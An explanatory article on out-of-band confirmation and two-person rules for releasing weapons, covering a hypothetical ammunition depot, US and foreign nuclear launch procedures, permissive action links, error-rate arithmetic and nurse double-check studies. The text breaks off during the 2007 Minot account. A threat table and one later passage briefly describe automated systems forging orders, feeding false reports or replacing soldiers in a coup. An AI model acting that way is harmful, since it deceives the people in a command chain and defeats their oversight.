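# Out-of-band human authorisation for releasing weapons and dangerous materials

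## What is out-of-band authorisation, and what does it guard against?

Out-of-band authorisation means holding back an act until a person has approved it through a different channel from the one that carried the request. Armed forces use versions of it before they release weapons or ammunition, and the same idea applies to radioactive material and dangerous pathogens. It is often used alongside the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in an act so that neither can do it alone. Both safeguards add some delay and at least one more human decision between an order and a release.

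### An order at a depot

In a hypothetical case, the duty officer at an ammunition depot receives a message late one night on the depot's ordinary message system. It bears the name of the region's commanding general and orders the depot to hand a consignment of shoulder-fired anti-tank rockets to a unit whose lorries will arrive before dawn. The officer could have the magazine open within an hour.

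Before doing so, the officer needs to find out whether the message is genuine, meaning that it came from the general and arrived unchanged; whether the general is entitled to give this order for this stock; and whether the order is lawful and sensible.

The answer to one question can easily be yes when the answer to another is no. A real message may come from a colonel who commands troops nearby but has no authority over the depot. A real message from the right general may ask for rockets for troops about to surround parliament. A forged message may request an ordinary delivery. Lawfulness and good sense are different things, since a lawful order can rest on a mistake, such as a report of an attack that never happened. They share a question here because the officer tests both by looking at what the order asks for and why.

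US military practice also separates these matters. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017), a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that service members must follow orders that are legal and come from appropriate command authority. He said they must question, and ultimately refuse, orders that fail on either count. At the same hearing, the Duke University scholar Peter Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the chain of command would recognise a valid, authenticated nuclear order "as also being legal", which authentication does not settle.

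Lawfulness is also the hardest of the three for a junior officer to act on. US military courts presume that orders are lawful, and *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that they have accepted disobedience only where an order is clearly unlawful. An order to load rockets on to lorries is rarely clearly unlawful. Any crime would lie in the rockets' intended use, which the depot officer may know nothing about. Junior people also tend to assume that somebody above them has checked. Kehler presented this as the intended design in the nuclear case, with senior commanders resolving legal doubts for the crews, who need complete confidence that they have done so.

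### Channels, second persons and codes

A channel is the path a message takes and the equipment and people that handle it on the way. Radio nets, email systems and couriers are all channels. Out-of-band confirmation means checking an order through a channel separate from the one it arrived by. The depot officer would ring regional headquarters on a number from the depot's own directory. Calling a number printed in the message would not confirm the order, because whoever wrote the message chose the number.

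The call is a stronger safeguard when the two channels are more separate. If one exchange carries both the depot's messages and its telephone calls, a single fault or break-in can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. The US Department of Defense's manual on protecting conventional arms and ammunition (2012, amended 2020) requires storage areas for missiles, ammunition and explosives to have a primary means of communication and a backup that works by a different mode. The rule is there so that staff can report emergencies. It does not require anyone to confirm a release order, but it means an officer at such a depot has a second channel available.

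The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define an out-of-band authenticator, in computer security, as a physical device, such as a smartphone, that the user controls and that communicates with the checking system over a channel separate from the primary one. The checking system sends a short-lived secret over one channel and must receive it back over the other, which links the two channels.

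The depot officer calls so that the general can hear the order read back and confirm its content, including the quantity and the recipient. Proof that somebody holds a particular telephone is not enough. If the officer asked only "did you send us an order tonight?", the general could truthfully say yes even if someone had altered the order on the way.

The two-person rule takes several forms. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares launch procedures in the nine nuclear-armed states, lists a physical form, in which two people must make simultaneous movements or enter separate parts of a code. In a legal form, a verifying official must be present with whoever gives the order. Some states may instead use two chains of command, for example one for launchers and one for warheads, each passing down its own orders.

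American definitions focus on the risk of one person acting alone. Under the US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, no lone individual may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The stated aim of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is to stop anyone working alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or doing something to it without permission. The Air Force also requires each member of the team to be able to spot such an error or breach promptly, which means each must understand the task.

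Conventional depots follow a looser version of the rule. The Department of Defense bars custodians of keys and locks from being armourers or having unaccompanied access to the storage areas those keys open. Anyone who enters unaccompanied needs written authorisation from the head of the activity.

An authentication code shows that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks a weapon or launcher that nobody can use without it. The best-known lock of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), which is built into a nuclear weapon. Lewis and Tertrais explain that both kinds of code are usually short strings of letters and numbers, but may be more complex electronic signals.

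If the message to the depot carried an authentication code that matched the depot's records, the officer could conclude both that the message was genuine and that the sender was entitled to order the release. This is convenient, but someone with a stolen code could deceive the officer on both points. A coded nuclear weapon has a further safeguard, because anyone who receives it by mistake still has to unlock it. The Department of Defense puts shoulder-fired missiles and rockets in a ready-to-fire state in its highest risk category, and these rockets can be fired without an enabling code from headquarters. The officer's decision to release them may therefore be the last chance to prevent their misuse.

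### What each safeguard stops

Suppose first that the message is a forgery. The officer rings headquarters, learns that the general sent no such order, and sends the lorries away empty. A second officer at the depot would have added little protection, because both would have read the same convincing message.

The confirming call is useless against a duty officer who plans to steal the rockets, because that officer is the person who would make it. Requiring a colleague to be present when the magazine opens is a real obstacle to the theft, unless the two collude.

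Finally, suppose that the general did send the order and wants the rockets for an unlawful purpose. The officer rings the general, who confirms the order, and the second officer agrees that the general has confirmed it. Both safeguards have worked as intended, but the rockets are still released, and the release is better documented than it would have been without them.

The official definition of an unauthorised launch reflects this limit. In its analyses of nuclear safety, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) defines it as a deliberate launch or release before the execution of an emergency war order. On that definition, a launch that carries out a president's properly transmitted order is never unauthorised, however bad the order. Once the president has ordered the use of nuclear weapons, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the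 courts can lawfully prevent it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). Modern Diplomacy's *The Ultimate Test of Illegal Orders* (2025) similarly says that virtually all the layers of protection against unauthorised firing operate below the president.

Confirmation and two-person rules do, however, involve more people in an order, and any of them may balk. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, an article based on their longer study, report that at least one American submarine captain said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime, which goes beyond asking whether the order is real. But they also expect that military discipline would lead people to carry out an order in the vast majority of cases. The safeguards give people an opportunity to refuse a bad order, but only their willingness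 to do so might stop it.

### Authority and ability

Authority is the legal right to order a release, and ability is the physical and technical power to carry it out. The general in the example has authority over the rockets but is an hour's drive from them. The depot officer has the ability to release them but has no right to do so without an order.

Nuclear-armed states deliberately separate the authority to order nuclear use from the ability to launch. Lewis and Tertrais found that in most of these states, perhaps all, the authority sits at a much higher level than the ability. They quote the launch-control expert Bruce Blair on the Soviet system, where the division was unusually clear. The president and defence minister had the right to use the weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the relevant commanders-in-chief together had the ability, so neither group could do much without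 the other.

In these terms, the two-person rule in a launch crew or a depot divides the ability to release weapons. It strengthens whoever holds the authority, because weapons are more likely to move only on that person's order. Requiring a general to get a second signature before giving the order would divide the authority itself, and different people would oppose that.

Ability can also be divided by giving custody, meaning physical possession of a weapon, its ammunition or a material, to a different body from the one that would use it. The Department of Defense describes such an arrangement for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. A US custodial unit holds the weapons, and an allied unit has the aircraft that would deliver them. The US unit transfers the weapons to the allied unit only after a valid nuclear control order has arrived by two command routes.

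### The always/never dilemma

Any check that can stop a bad release can also hold up a good one. Feaver calls this conflict the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. In his testimony, he ties "always" to deterrence, since an enemy who believed that a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early. "Never" matters because even a single detonation might set off an escalation that nobody could halt.

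Measures that serve one half can damage the other. Feaver's example is giving lower-level commanders the power to use nuclear weapons. This frustrates an enemy who hopes to disarm the country in one blow, but it raises the risk that someone confused in battle fires a weapon without authorisation. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate this power early in a crisis endanger strategic stability, meaning rivals' ability to get through a crisis without nuclear war.

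The depot officer faces a small version of the dilemma when headquarters does not answer the call. If the rule forbids releasing rockets without confirmation, a broken telephone line can leave a garrison short of ammunition during a real attack. If the rule allows release after a fixed wait, confirmation protects the rockets only while the telephones work. Neither rule is obviously right, and a depot near a tense border might reasonably choose differently from one in a country with a history of coups.

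Tightening the rule can also produce what Feaver calls a "paradox of control", in which restrictions from above push subordinates towards work-arounds that their superiors do not know about or do not fully understand. If confirmation takes an hour for every routine delivery, staff will probably soon change or bypass it, whatever the manual requires.

Nobody achieves "never" in the literal sense of ruling out all unauthorised use. The Department of Defense defines use control as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and its glossary defines preventing an event as minimising its possibility, without absolute assurance. In practice, people argue about how small the remaining risk should be and how much readiness to give up to reduce it.

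### Five threats

The same consignment of rockets could go astray in at least five ways, and they do not all attack the same question.

| Threat | At the depot | Question under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Someone with no legitimate access forges the general's message | Is the message genuine? |
| Insider | Someone with legitimate access misuses it, as when a staff officer issues a release that only the general may order | Is the sender entitled? |
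| Armed faction | A colonel preparing a coup orders rockets for loyal troops | Is the sender entitled? |
| Lawful leader acting unlawfully | The general, or the president above, orders rockets for use against parliament | Is the order lawful and sensible? |
| Automated system | Software imitates the general, issues an order that no person approved, or supplies a false report that prompts a real order | Any of the three |

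Some of these threats can also bypass the questions. An insider with access to the magazine needs no order, so the Department of Defense requires security plans to address theft by employees with authorised access, through background checks, monitoring and inventories. An armed faction can try to take the weapons by force. The officer may then know that the colonel has no right to the rockets, but that knowledge helps only if the officer can delay, raise the alarm or keep the ammunition out of reach.

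Unlike the others, the automated system can either deceive the officer or replace the officer and everyone else who would have handled the order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes autonomous weapons and robots that fully replace human soldiers and obey a single person or a small group. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). That instruction mainly addresses whether the person giving an order is entitled to give it. A machine that followed the chain of command perfectly would refuse the rebellious colonel's order but could still carry out an unlawful one from the general.

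## How is an order to use a nuclear weapon checked?

The depot officer could ring headquarters, but a missile crew may have only minutes to act on a launch order, and an attack may already have cut the lines back to whoever sent it. American nuclear forces therefore hand out the means of confirmation in advance. Crews keep sealed code cards in a safe, delivered earlier and by a different route from the order. When an order arrives, they compare its codes with those on the card. The card acts as a kind of second channel that works even when every telephone is dead, but unlike a call, it doesn't let the crew ask the sender anything.

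Governments keep much of the procedure secret, so the public picture combines official handbooks with the recollections of former officials, and these sometimes conflict.

### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can now order the use of American nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use them against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how later presidents withdrew such permissions. The last formal one, held by the commander of North American air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. Orders are simpler to check now that a valid one can come only from the president.

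If the president is responding to a warning of attack, warning teams check the warning itself by comparing satellite and radar data. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can detect the missile about ten minutes after it takes off. The two rely on different physical principles, so a fault that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to affect the other. But there may not be time to compare them. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president might therefore give the order before any radar data is available.

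When discussion turns to nuclear options, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main command post, opens a formal decision conference. The president can choose from prepared options, which lawyers have already reviewed, or ask for a new one if time allows.

The officer then has to confirm that the speaker is the president, not an impostor. The president has a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with a code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. Lewis and Tertrais describe a brief exchange in which the officer issues a challenge and the president gives the matching response. The exchange shows only that the speaker has the president's card, although senior officials on the call would probably notice a stranger.

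The card that holds what are popularly called "the nuclear codes" does not unlock any weapons. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. A missing card mainly threatens the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because a president who cannot prove his identity may be unable to give an order.

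Nobody has to countersign the order, although people have long debated whether somebody should. Public sources disagree about who helps to authenticate it. According to a 2016 congressional fact sheet that Lewis and Tertrais found, the defence secretary confirms that the order came from the president, but William Perry, a former defence secretary, says the order can reach commanders without passing through the secretary. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would join the conference to authenticate the order but was outside the chain of command. Neither official has a veto in any of these accounts.

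The command centre next turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a coded text reportedly about 150 characters long. The message specifies the strike plan and launch time, and contains authentication codes and the enabling codes for the missiles and warheads. Knight-Boyle estimates that the centre could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

Other command posts can take over if the Pentagon is destroyed, so that a real order still gets through. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a second centre at Strategic Command in Nebraska and two types of airborne command post. They write that at least one of the four larger aircraft is always in the air, whereas Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes.

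The authentication codes in the message have to stop an enemy from inventing an order or altering a real one. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates the two risks with a made-up code. A commander can send one of two orders, "attack Russia" or "attack China", as a number between 000 and 999. Even numbers mean one country and odd numbers the other, and a genuine order always leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Someone who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order. But 12, 349 and 686 are all valid, so anyone who sees one real order and understands it can work out a valid order to attack the other country. A designer has to keep the chances of both invention and alteration low. The depot officer who reads the whole order back to the general faces the same problem.

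Where the order is received, at least two people take the sealed authenticator out of its safe and compare it with the message to check that the order came from someone with access to the current codes. This is meant to guard against a forged order from outside the system and an unauthorised one from an officer elsewhere within it.

### Two people, and then two crews

It takes several people to carry out an authentic order, a requirement meant to guard against an insider, in this case a crew member who wants to launch without an order. On a ballistic-missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter their own combination to open a double safe containing the authenticator and a firing key. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the launch itself would involve four people: the captain, navigation officer, missile officer and launch control officer.

 

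Crews launch land-based missiles by vote. Five crews of two officers share responsibility for a squadron of 50 missiles. After authenticating the order, both members of a crew turn their launch controls at the same moment, which sends one vote to the missiles. In the older Titan II silos, the switches were too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

A launch needs votes from two of five crews. This resembles k-of-n approval, a rule that any k of n named people must approve an act before it can go ahead, but with crews instead of people. One rogue crew cannot launch alone, but four crews would have to withhold their votes to stop an authentic order. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force, presents the vote as a way both to prevent one crew from "going rogue" and to let the others override a crew that tries to block an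 authorised launch. An aircraft can also launch the missiles if the underground crews are out of action.

Wiese quotes an officer who says that one crew cannot launch by itself, but Lewis and Tertrais cite a former launch officer's claim that one crew could in some circumstances. Public sources do not show which account is correct today.

The last checks are in the weapon system. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear matters handbook, missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. The textbook chapter sums up the American rule for a detonation as "authorization, environment, intent". The president must authorise the use, the weapon must sense the conditions of a real flight (such as a missile's acceleration), and the commander on the spot must send an unmistakable signal to use it.

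Environmental sensors and intent signals mostly guard against accidents, and the Department of Defense can set a numerical limit on their probability. In normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The chapter gives no such limit for deliberate misuse, which is understandable because a person trying to get past a lock does not behave like a random fault.

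### What the crews cannot judge

A crew that has completed all these steps knows that the order is authentic but has little means of finding out whether it is wise. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground launch centre do not learn why the president gave the order or whether an attack on the United States is under way, so they have no basis for judging whether the order is lawful.

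The people who could judge an order are higher up, at the command centre and at Strategic Command, where staff can see the warning data and speak to the president. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If the answer was no, he would have paused to find out why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. He would have had most room to do this when no attack was under way. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

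Crew selection also makes a launch crew less likely to refuse a reckless president's order. The Air Force screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons for reliability, and Wiese explains that this weeds out people who might not turn their keys when ordered, as well as people who might launch without an order.

The Pentagon's aims for nuclear command and control, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, include preventing accidents, theft and unauthorised use, but not preventing a bad decision by the president. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, Dumbacher makes the same distinction between past reforms, which dealt with rogue commanders and mistakes, and current proposals, which try to prevent an unwise first strike.

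### How weapons came to have locks

Permissive action links grew out of concern about the nuclear weapons that the United States had stationed at allied bases in Europe by around 1960. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried that American control over these weapons was nominal. *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account of a German or Turkish aircraft ready on a runway with a foreign pilot and working nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, an American weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

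The United States had authority over that weapon and formal custody of it, but the pilot had most of the ability to use it. A coded lock would move part of that ability back to Washington without moving the bomb.

Kennedy ordered this in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160) in June 1962. It required technical means of American control over the roughly 7,000 weapons then dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The memorandum came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although the textbook chapter presents it as a response to the crisis. According to the chapter, officials justified the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, while the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, worried most about an American officer acting alone. The two motives are hard to separate because the same lock hinders both foreigners and a lone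 American officer.

Many in the military objected to the locks because they added a step that could fail, and commanders feared that in a real war the code would arrive late or never. The navy also argued that no foreign forces had custody of its weapons at sea and that submarines are hard to reach by radio. Officers came to accept the locks partly because they could then disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Even so, installation was slow. In 1974, more than a decade after Kennedy's order, the defence secretary learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PAL. Submarine-launched missiles did not all require an outside code until about 1997.

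If every weapon's PAL had the same code, a technician who learned it while servicing one bomb could unlock them all. Giving each weapon its own code would avoid this, but a president who wanted to release only one group of weapons would then have to send an enormous list of codes. Designers therefore needed a master code that the system could use to derive the code for each weapon, but that nobody could work out from any one weapon's code. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American systems now do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse.

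Some weapons also have a protection system that senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically destroys them. A thief would then have a damaged weapon and dangerous material, which is still a hazard but a much smaller one than a working bomb. The Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has every such feature.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

The best-known story about these locks comes from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile. He claimed that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. In a 2004 essay he argued that the Air Force had worried more about obstacles to a fast launch than about an unauthorised launch, and had violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive, NSAM 160. The directive did not formally cover Minuteman, because it dealt with weapons assigned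 to NATO and the Minuteman missiles stood in silos in the United States.

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had really been eight zeros. The military replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on correspondence seen by *Foreign Policy*.

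Blair (2015) responded by citing a technical manual for crews, in force in 1973, which stated that the code switches would be set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". The manual does not prove that the switches stayed at zeros during a launch, so Blair also relied on the launch checklist, which had no step for entering any other code, and on his own memory of the job. His most persuasive evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install a new panel, so that crews would have to receive the code in the order itself. The programme would have made little sense if the crews had not already had the code.

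The dispute over the digits therefore matters less than it seems. Blair gives strong evidence that crews could unlock their missiles without a code from outside before 1977, and the denial, as reported, does not address this. Protection against a rogue launch came from the two-person rule, the second crew's vote and the screening of personnel.

The Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one crew member sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the requirement for two alert people, and it needed a technical safeguard to compensate. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, so the two-person rule was weaker in practice than on paper for much of the period when the missiles had no effective code lock.

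Crews today depend on codes that maintenance teams have to change at the missile sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that the work takes up to 20 hours at a site and needs extra security staff.

### Six other nuclear-armed states

Other countries combine the same elements differently. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais and describes arrangements as of early 2019. The warheads column is the most likely to be out of date, because several of these states were changing their forces at the time.

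| State | Who may order use | Where a second person enters | Are warheads kept apart from launchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | The defence minister and chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation; two officers act together at launch. Uncertain: whether either senior figure can block an order | Uncertain. A separate directorate handles warheads for land and air forces, but it may not need a separate order |
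| United Kingdom | Prime minister | A civilian and a military official authenticate the order; two people check it at each later stage | Not on submarines on patrol (inferred, as all British weapons are sea-launched) |
| France | President | The head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a code; a separate security chain verifies the order; crews act in pairs | Not on submarines on patrol (inferred). Unclear for aircraft |
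| China | Central Military Commission; in practice probably its chairman, Xi Jinping | At least two officers must act together at several steps. Secret: who they are | Yes up to 2019, but submarine patrols would require warheads on board |
| India | Prime minister, through a political council | The national security adviser may authenticate the order; a two-person rule is likely lower down | Uncertain. Civilian agencies used to hold the warheads, but a 2017 doctrine assigns them to the military command |
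| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers, chaired by the prime minister | The committee seeks consensus and can fall back on a majority; two or three people act together lower down | The forces that would fire them do not control them in peacetime. Uncertain: how far apart they are |

The second column varies less than these countries' constitutions would suggest. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* concludes that authority appears to rest with a single leader in practically every nuclear-armed state. Pakistan seems to be the main exception, although its committee is hard to assess from outside. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the military holds a majority on it, but by their own count it has five civilians and at most five officers.

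The countries differ more in how they involve a second person. The most common method, used by American, Russian and French crews, is to require two people to act together to launch. As at the depot, this hinders a lone insider but does not protect against a forged order that has deceived both people.

Splitting a code can place the second person higher in the chain of command. In the Soviet system, according to Blair's earlier research, the president and the defence minister each had to send a code, and the chief of the General Staff combined the two and added his own. A former Pakistani official has described an enabling code divided between three people. If two people each hold half of an eight-digit code, either of them has only four digits left to guess, which cuts the possibilities from 100 million to 10,000. The textbook chapter describes a better method, in which each person holds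 a full-length number and the two numbers add up to the code. If the numbers are suitably random, neither person can learn anything about the code from their own number.

France relies more than the others on a separate verifying authority. One chain carries out the president's order, and a second checks that the order came from a legitimate authority and that the forces execute exactly what the president ordered. The second chain usually includes a dedicated unit of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. The verifiers report through the defence minister's office, so a commander who wanted to misuse a weapon would have to deal with people outside his own command.

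Putting launchers and warheads under separate chains of command goes further. The analyst Gregory Kulacki holds that Chinese missiles and warheads come under different commands, each of which receives its own order from the top. If he is right, a rebellious missile commander would have no warheads for his missiles. The arrangement slows a launch, and it cannot work on a submarine that goes to sea ready to fire. India may already have given up part of this protection. If its military command controls both warheads and delivery systems, as the 2017 doctrine states, India no longer separates civilian custody from military use.

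Britain relies least on coded locks. Its Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that PAL-type safeguards were not relevant to its submarines because so many people on board have to act together. The submarines carry what the crew needs to arm the missiles in safes under the officers' control, along with a letter from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to submarine captains, and past options have included retaliating, holding fire and leaving the choice to the captain. No outside lock prevents a launch without an order if enough of the officers on board agree to it. The British government accepted this because it did not want a surviving submarine to be unable to fire for lack of a code from a destroyed capital.

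## How much protection does a second person add?

Britain relies on the number of people aboard its submarines as a safeguard, which makes sense only if an extra person usually stops what the others would let through. A second person adds much less protection when both people tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Two approvers and a shared mistake

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any real depot. Suppose that two officers must each approve an order before the depot releases rockets, and that each wrongly approves 1% of the orders they ought to refuse. If their mistakes are independent, so that one officer's mistake makes the other's no more likely, the chance that both approve a bad order is:

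0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

One officer would let through 1 bad order in 100, and two would let through 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each officer's mistakes have a cause that affects both of them, such as a false entry in a register that they both consult. That cause operates in 0.1% of cases, and both officers then approve. Their other mistakes, 0.9% each, remain independent. The chance that both approve is now:

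0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, or about 0.11%

This is roughly eleven times the rate for independent officers, although the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each officer's mistakes. The second officer is still well worth having, because the depot lets through about 1 bad order in 925 instead of 1 in 100.

A third officer who consulted the same register would lower the joint error rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the shared portion of errors, perhaps by giving the second officer a separate source of information, would cut the two-officer rate to about 0.06%. In general, if each officer errs at rate p and a fraction β of those errors is shared, the joint rate is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². When p is small enough, the first term is larger than the second.

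The sum assumes that mistakes are accidental. Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that security systems have to cope with intelligent people, who may think of a plan that the designers did not. Such an attacker would look for weaknesses the two officers share, so a shared fraction of a tenth may be optimistic for a deliberate attack.

### What it costs to need both

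Either officer may also be ill, asleep or out of reach. If each is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the other, a rule that requires both will block about 4% of proper orders (1 − 0.98²).

A k-of-n rule can reduce this cost. If any two of three named officers may approve, the rule blocks a proper order only when at least two are missing:

(3 × 0.02² × 0.98) + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%

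But three different pairs of officers could now make a mistake together, instead of one. With independent mistakes, the wrongful rate rises to:

(3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

| Rule | Bad orders approved, independent mistakes | Bad orders approved, a tenth of mistakes shared by all | Proper orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 4% |
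| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 6% |

These rules illustrate the always/never dilemma, since requiring both officers to approve stops more bad orders but also holds up more proper ones. A depot with 1,000 proper orders a year would have about 40 of them held up, against about one under the two-of-three rule. Staff would see delays most weeks but hardly ever see the benefit, because the depot might go for years without receiving a bad order.

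The two-of-three rule looks better still in the third column, where a shared cause dominates and letting a third officer approve raises the wrongful rate only from 0.11% to 0.12%. But a thief who needs two corrupt officers has more people to approach. Absences can also have a shared cause, such as a failed telephone exchange that cuts off all three officers at once. If a tenth of absences had such a cause, the two-of-three rule would block about 0.3% of proper orders instead of 0.12%.

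Someone has to decide how many people will hold keys, whether a clerk counts the signatures or cryptography enforces the rule. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends having enough keyholders that two will still be ready and able to act after combat losses. It also warns that a deputy who already holds half of the code must not inherit the commander's half if the commander dies.

### Do second checkers work independently?

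Hospitals offer the best evidence, because nurses routinely check one another's work and researchers can watch them. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes how her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 patients in a paediatric hospital. The hospital required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, in which each nurse works through the steps without hints from the other.

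Only 1% of those doses received an independent check. For 93%, the nurses shared information as they went, such as by naming the drug before the second nurse had looked at it. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nurses skipped or cut short the check for only 231 doses. It also cannot show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did only 36 of them.

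Where the second check was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and errors were less common when they did (29 per 100 against 37). Less experienced nurses asked for a check more often, so they may have been asking when they were unsure. An officer who rings headquarters because an order looks odd is probably paying more attention than one who rings because the manual requires it.

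Westbrook's team then enforced independent checking in a simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two paediatric hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in independent pairs. The pairs caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses working alone. If each nurse misses 34% of errors and the misses are independent, a pair should miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. The depot formula gives that result if about 60% of each nurse's mistakes are shared.

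Some of the planted errors were presumably hard for anyone to spot. The nurses also seem to have tried less hard in pairs, which psychologists call social loafing. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error in pairs than alone. That figure must be for each nurse individually, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors. Pairs did better than individuals only among nurses with at least five years' experience, detecting 83% of errors compared with 63%. Among newer nurses, pairs did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

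People can check the right step and still miss the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors remained when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double checks or do them less rigorously. They list interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse free, and they cite earlier work suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Military rank could easily make that hesitation worse.

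Dropping the requirement for independent double checks seems to have done little harm in at least one hospital unit, the subject of *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024). According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical error, double-checked doses had no lower rate of medication errors in data covering 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months. One unit's experience cannot settle the question, and *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence either way. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* supports the practice for selected high-risk medicines, provided that staff do it properly. A five-year British programme described by Halligan (2025) should give a firmer answer because it ends in a controlled trial of single-checking.

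Hospitals double-check to catch honest mistakes. At a depot, the second person also has to deter theft, and a colleague who barely reads the paperwork may still notice someone loading a crate into a private car. The hospital findings therefore apply mainly to approvals, where the second person contributes only attention.

### Four checks at Minot

If one person misses an error 1 time in 10, five people may all miss it more often than the 1 time in 100,000 that multiplying the odds suggests. *Nuclear Command and Control* remarks that the US Air Force accepted that calculation until a flight in August 2007.

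A B-52 bomber was due to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, six on a pylon under each wing. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot changed the movement plan to replace one of the pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiry, but did not update the documents that crews used from day to day. The crews therefore fetched the original pylon, whose six missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

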